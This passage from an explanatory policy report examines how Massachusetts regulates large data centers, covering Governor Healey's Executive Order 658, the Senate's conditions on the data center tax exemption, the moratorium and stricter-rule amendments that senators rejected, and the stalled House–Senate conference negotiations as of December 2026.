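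A city whose zoning prohibits data centers can already refuse one regardless of the state's position, so the order adds little in Holyoke, Shutesbury or any community with a moratorium. It matters more where zoning allows data centers by right. New Bedford's mayor, Jon Mitchell, told the City Council in September that zoning in parts of the city does. A developer planning more than 25 MW there would now need a community benefits agreement, and the community could use that requirement to bargain or to refuse.

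Even then, the city or town's refusal might not be final. The developer could ask other "key stakeholders" to sign instead, and the Office of Environmental Justice and Equity could accept their agreement. The governor seems to intend otherwise, since she said that developers need a community's "buy-in" and that this would typically come from the agreement. The state's standards could settle the question by requiring the city or town to sign.

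Neighboring communities have less power. The Framework says developers should talk to them and avoid burdening them, but a data center in Westfield apparently wouldn't need Southwick's agreement, even if it raised electricity prices there.

The larger uncertainty is whether a state agency may refuse a permit because an agreement is missing. Statutes give agencies their power to issue permits and set out what an applicant must prove. If a developer met every requirement of the state's air pollution law but MassDEP refused the air permit because the town wouldn't sign an agreement, the developer could sue and argue that MassDEP had added a condition the Legislature never approved.

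Pierce Atwood's lawyers say that, in general, an executive order can't amend state or municipal law or bypass the normal process for making laws and regulations. The order says it doesn't require any action inconsistent with state or federal law. A developer could quote that section to argue that MassDEP has to issue the permit. The state could reply that its environmental laws give agencies broad discretion to protect public health, and that the agencies are amending their regulations properly. The Framework acknowledges that the state needs new legislation in some areas.

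The payment raises a similar issue. Because the money goes toward other people's electric bills, a developer might call the payment a tax, which only the Legislature can impose. The state could point out that electricity suppliers have made alternative compliance payments for years, but those suppliers sell electricity to the public, while a data center only uses it.

These arguments would be much weaker if the Legislature put the conditions into statute. A statute would also last longer, because any governor can revoke an executive order.

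### Criticism from environmental groups

The environmental groups that criticized the order mostly thought it was a good start. In *Healey Executive Order Strengthens Data Center Safeguards, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the Conservation Law Foundation called it a step in the right direction but said the state also had to address the harm from existing data centers. Adam Reynolds, a lawyer at the foundation, said that Lowell "could have had a very different experience" if such protections had existed earlier.

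The order covers an expansion only if it adds more than 25 MW. There is no public figure for the capacity of Markley's Lowell site, so it is hard to know whether any of its expansions would have qualified. Healey declined to speculate. A threshold based on the number of diesel generators, or on a site's total demand after an expansion, would be more likely to cover a case like this one.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Gov. Healey Data Center Executive Order Can Strengthen Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) praised the clean power requirement but objected that the order doesn't require a cumulative impact analysis, which looks at a project's pollution together with what people nearby already breathe. The Framework does tell developers to consider existing burdens and recommends a state mapping tool, MassEnviroScreen, to identify them. But a developer could look at the map and still build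 in a heavily polluted neighborhood.

Tyndal (2026), in *AI data centers are coming for Massachusetts*, an opinion article in CommonWealth Beacon, called the order an important first step but wanted the state to eliminate the tax exemption and pause new data centers. A statewide pause would also cover projects below 25 MW and protect towns that haven't passed their own rules, but it would stop smaller data centers that some communities might welcome.

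Fifteen states were considering moratoriums by September. When reporters asked Healey why Massachusetts wasn't, she answered that "we actually have rules," but many of those rules were still unwritten three months later. For now, the order may work much like a pause on projects above 25 MW, because a developer can't easily prove that it meets standards the agencies haven't finished.

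## What would the Legislature change, and can it act in time?

The Senate voted on 1 July 2026 to attach conditions to the data center tax exemption. The conditions are a small part of a long energy affordability bill, and in early December House and Senate negotiators still hadn't agreed on a final version. If the bill doesn't reach Governor Healey by 5 January 2027, the whole bill, including the conditions, will fail.

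The proposed rules would apply only to companies that want the tax break. Senators rejected a statewide pause on large data centers and a proposal to make all large data centers meet strict terms.

### The two energy bills

Healey proposed an energy bill in May 2025. The House passed its version, H.5175, on 26 February 2026, and the Senate passed S.3143 by 32–8 four months later. The amended Senate bill is numbered S.3166. Supporters of the House bill say it would save customers $9 billion over ten years, and supporters of the Senate bill say $14 billion, according to MAPC's *Senate Energy Affordability Bill Summary (S.3166)* (2026), a comparison by Greater Boston's regional planning agency.

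It is unclear whether the House bill has any rules for data centers. MAPC points out many similarities between the two bills but lists no House counterpart to the Senate's data center section. Some representatives proposed one in an amendment, *Data Center Distribution Buildout Green Energy Mandate and Tariff*, which would make electric companies charge data centers a special set of rates. Its co-sponsors included Lindsay Sabadosa of Northampton and Vanna Howard of Lowell, who has since moved to the Senate. The House adopted three packages that combined many amendments, but it is unclear whether they included this one.

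One part of the House bill could affect data centers indirectly. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to energy affordability, clean power and economic competitiveness* (2026) would return at least 70% of alternative compliance payments to electric customers. Executive Order 658 applies the same kind of payment to large data centers that don't obtain enough clean power. But the House wrote its rule before the order existed and for payments by electricity suppliers, so legislators would have to state in the final bill whether the rule also covers payments by data centers.

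### The Senate's conditions for the tax exemption

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Data Center Tax Credits*, an amendment by Howard, contains the Senate's terms. A data center would have to meet requirements in eight areas to get and keep the exemption. Healey's Framework, published the week before, lists the same areas. The Executive Office of Economic Development, which runs the exemption program, would write the requirements.

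| Area | What the requirements must address | What the state would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Clean power, affordability, reliability and the state's climate law | How much of the power must be clean |
| Efficiency and flexibility | Using less power and easing the strain on the grid | How far a site must cut its use at peak times |
| Water | Conservation, reuse, wastewater and protection of existing users | How much water a site may use |
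| Public health | Air quality, the environment and cumulative impacts | Whether to allow diesel generators |
| Labor | Apprenticeships and labor agreements | Which agreements to require |
| Community | Engagement and benefits that suit local needs | Who has to agree to the benefits |
| Economy | Jobs, innovation and support for businesses | How many jobs, beyond the existing minimum |
| Openness | Reporting, disclosure and independent verification | What to publish and how often |

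Data centers that cut their demand at peak times could save other customers a lot of money, because New England pays for enough power plants to cover its highest peak. If the 900 MW campus in Sutton could cut its use by a third during the few hours of the year when the grid is most strained, the region would need about 300 MW less capacity.

The Greenfield Recorder reported in July that Howard's amendment would require data centers to use their own clean energy, phase out fossil-fuel backup power and pay for new gas infrastructure. Those terms probably come from an earlier draft. The version senators adopted sets no such rules directly, so the administration could write requirements that are weak or so strict that few developers would accept them.

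The amendment would also give officials discretion they now lack to refuse, limit, suspend or revoke the exemption if a data center failed the new requirements. But the amendment doesn't mention the automatic approval of late applications, so that rule would presumably stay. It also doesn't provide for recovering the tax a company saved before it broke the rules.

Passing these conditions could bring the tax break back, because Healey paused applications until the state had stronger protections. The amendment gives the state 60 days after the law takes effect to issue emergency regulations. If the law took effect on 15 January, the regulations would be due by 16 March, and Healey would then have much less reason to keep the program closed.

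The conditions have no minimum size in megawatts, so they could apply to a 20 MW project like Holyoke's, which is too small for the executive order. But its developer could avoid them by paying the sales tax. If the state required clean power for all of the site's electricity, at an extra $35 per megawatt-hour, the developer would pay about $6.1 million more a year for power and save $2.6 million a year in sales tax on that power. Even if the entire $200 million project were taxable, the one-time saving of $12.5 million would cover the difference for less than four years. A developer who didn't expect to replace much equipment might give up the exemption.

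### Proposals that went further

Senator Michael Moore, who represents part of the Worcester area, wanted a statewide moratorium. His amendment to the energy bill, *Data Center Moratorium and Coordination Council*, would have barred state agencies and municipalities from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more before 1 November 2027. It would have stopped the projects in Holyoke, Westfield and Sutton, and kept towns from approving large data centers even if they wanted them.

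During the pause, a 13-member council would have studied other states' data center laws, forecasts of electricity demand, ways to protect customers' bills, and secrecy agreements. The state's energy commissioner would have chaired it, and other members would have represented state agencies, utilities, municipalities, labor, environmental groups and residents of communities with data centers. The council would also have advised municipalities, which might have spared several small cities from each doing much the same research. Its report would have been due on 1 October 2027, a month before the pause ended, leaving legislators little time to act on it.

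Senators rejected the moratorium and another Moore amendment, on data centers' energy costs. Moore then tried to add both to a separate economic development bill. *A proposed moratorium on data centers hits resistance in Mass. Senate* (Wolman, 2026) reported that the moratorium gained 13 sponsors in the 40-member Senate. Moore believed that more senators supported it and planned to force a recorded vote, but Senate leaders told him that the measure would not survive negotiations with the House even if the Senate passed it. He withdrew both amendments on 23 July.

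According to Moore, the leaders saw no strong need for a moratorium because Massachusetts hadn't become a hub for data centers. He called this "a contradiction" while the state had a tax break to attract them. The leaders' argument has looked weaker since the $16 billion Sutton proposal became public in November. But Healey had signed her executive order by then, and it gives the state other ways to slow that project.

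Chris Anderson, president of the Massachusetts High Technology Council, a group of technology executives, opposed Moore's proposals. He said rules making data centers harder or more expensive to build would send investment and jobs to other states. He is probably right about some projects, but Massachusetts' electricity prices already gave developers a strong reason to build elsewhere.

Howard also proposed stricter rules as an amendment to the economic development bill, numbered S.3213. Under the text from the Massachusetts Legislature (2026), a new or expanded data center with a peak demand of at least 20 MW would have had to:

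- get all of its electricity from new clean sources, on the site or connected to New England's grid
- show that solar panels and batteries couldn't provide its backup power before using fossil-fuel generators, and then replace those generators in stages by 2040
- pay for any new gas pipelines that its on-site generation needed
- prove that its water use would not raise other customers' water bills or hold back new housing
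- study its pollution together with what people nearby already breathe
- sign a community benefits agreement and use a project labor agreement, which sets the terms of construction work with unions

Data centers that broke these rules would have lost the tax exemption and been unable to get or renew state and local permits. Existing data centers above the size limit would have had to publish their emissions and water use in real time. Neighbors in Lowell have wanted such information about Markley's generators, but it is unclear whether that site is large enough to have been covered.

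The amendment was stricter than the executive order. It had a lower size threshold and did not let developers pay a fee instead of buying clean power. It also counted a site's total demand, which would have closed the order's apparent loophole for data centers that expand in stages.

The backup power rules would have been hard to meet. An operator would need 960 megawatt-hours of batteries to run a 20 MW site for two days. At an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $192 million, almost as much as the entire Holyoke project.

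Howard's amendment would also have required electric companies to create special rates for data centers, with long contracts, minimum charges and exit fees. Suppose a company spends $40 million on a substation for a data center and plans to recover the money evenly over 20 years. If the data center closes after five years, the company's other customers could have to pay the remaining $30 million without an exit fee to cover it.

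The Senate rejected the amendment by voice vote, so there is no public record of how each senator voted. The account of the voice vote comes from *MA Senate Passes Its Economic Development Bill. What Happened During the Debate?*, a post by Progressive Mass, an advocacy group that supported the amendment.

### Where western Massachusetts legislators stand

Senator John Velis, a moratorium skeptic whose district includes Westfield and Holyoke, proposed an amendment to the energy bill that would have made data centers of 20 MW or more pay the full cost of their electricity and water. The amendment treated a campus of connected buildings as one data center, so a developer couldn't have avoided the requirement by splitting a project into smaller buildings.

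Senator John Velis's amendment also required electric distribution companies to track data center costs separately. That requirement probably would not have covered the municipal utilities in Holyoke and Westfield, since state law treats them as a separate category. Velis said in *Velis Files Amendment on Data Center Cost Responsibility* that the aim was to ensure that communities were "never left footing the bill."

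Senators rejected Velis's amendment, but he told the Greenfield Recorder that he was pleased with Howard's, which he called a "codification" of Healey's Framework. Howard's amendment would put the eight areas in statute, but state officials could change the detailed requirements by rewriting the regulations, so Velis was only partly right when he also described it as setting restrictions in stone.

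Howard proposed the tax conditions with Jo Comerford, who represents Northampton and Greenfield; Paul Mark, whose district includes the Berkshires; and Adam Gómez of Springfield. All three also co-sponsored Howard's stricter July amendment, as did Jacob Oliveira of Ludlow. None of the four was among the seven senators named on Moore's refiled moratorium, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Data Center Moratorium and Coordination Council*, though six more senators signed on later.

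Ferland (2026) reported in *Comerford backs Senate energy affordability bill with $14B in projected savings* that Comerford supported the Senate energy bill as a whole. She added a section that would let local boards charge developers of clean energy projects for outside experts. Another would have state regulators consider by October 2027 whether to change the profits they allow gas and electric utilities.

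### What a statute could do that an executive order can't

An executive order directs state agencies to use powers they already have. A statute can give them new powers, and a later governor can't cancel it alone. Repealing it takes a vote of both chambers and the governor's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

The Senate's bill would give this protection only to the tax conditions. Senators passed it two months before Healey signed Executive Order 658, and it doesn't require a data center to have a community benefits agreement before getting permits. Even if the bill became law unchanged, that requirement would still rest on the order alone.

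Healey also can't repeal the tax exemption or add new legal conditions to it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers by executive order in July, but she too needed legislation to repeal her state's tax breaks, Wolman reported.

The Legislature could also rewrite the Zoning Act. It could confirm that cities and towns may ban data centers, let them do so by a simple majority, or stop developers from freezing the old zoning by filing a plan. Or it could give data centers the kind of protection solar projects have, which would put Holyoke's ban at risk. The Senate's text does none of this and states that its tax conditions don't limit local zoning.

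Congress could override both the state and its cities and towns. Some progressive Democrats in Congress have pushed for a national moratorium, which could block a data center even in a town that wanted one.

### The negotiations

The conference committee has three members from each chamber, and two of the six are Republicans. Senator Mike Barrett announced on 16 July that he would lead the Senate's side (*Barrett tapped to lead Senate negotiations*, 2026). Formal talks began at the end of the month.

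In earlier sessions, legislators would have faced a deadline of 31 July, but new rules let this committee keep working until January. Some advocates complained that voters would go to the September primary without knowing where their legislators stood, according to MASSterList's *Beacon Hill's deadline change brings campaign considerations into energy bill timing*. Senator Bruce Tarr, one of the Republican negotiators, said he was thinking of November as the month when heating bills start to arrive, but the negotiators had not reached a deal by the end of that month.

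Two of the main disagreements have little to do with data centers. The House wants to cut $1 billion from Mass Save, a program that helps people insulate their homes and buy efficient appliances. That is about 22% of the program's three-year budget, according to Canary Media's *Massachusetts Senate preserves energy-efficiency funding in new bill*. The cut would lower a charge on customers' bills fairly quickly, but homes left uninsulated would use more energy for years. The Senate left out the cut, and Barrett opposes it.

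The Senate wants to end a program that helps gas companies recover the cost of replacing leaky pipes. Gas pipes last for decades, so customers could still be paying for new ones after many homes have switched to electric heat. But ending the program would not eliminate the cost of repairing leaks.

The data center conditions are probably easier to settle, since they follow Governor Healey's Framework. But they still depend on the rest of the deal, because each chamber must accept or reject the compromise as a whole. Healey can't strike out individual sections either, because the bill doesn't spend state money.

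By late November, it looked uncertain whether the Legislature would act in time. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported on 17 November that Michael Moran, the House majority leader, did not expect the Legislature to finish all 13 of its outstanding bills. A week later, the energy bill's top negotiators warned that their talks could fall apart (Wolman, 2026, *'We're at a sensitive moment'*). The Senate's lead negotiator called a deal "still very viable but problematic," while his House counterpart said that talks were "progressing" (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026, *'The hour is late'*).

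The talks had still produced no agreement on 3 December, when Paula Garcia (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists called them a stalemate in *Massachusetts Needs to Stop Debating and Address the Energy Affordability Crisis Now*. She wrote that Massachusetts had "zero protections" to keep customers from paying for data centers' power. That leaves out the executive order, although the state hadn't finished the rules needed to put much of it into effect.

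### What happens if there is no deal

If the bill expires on 5 January, the tax exemption will stay in state law without the Senate's new conditions. Healey could keep refusing applications, at the risk of a lawsuit. Her executive order and the local bans and moratoriums would remain in force.

Legislators would have to file a new bill. The current one will have taken about 20 months from Healey's proposal to the January deadline. If the next took as long, it would pass around September 2028. By then, the moratoriums in Westfield, Greenfield and Northampton would have expired, even with every extension those cities' drafts allow.
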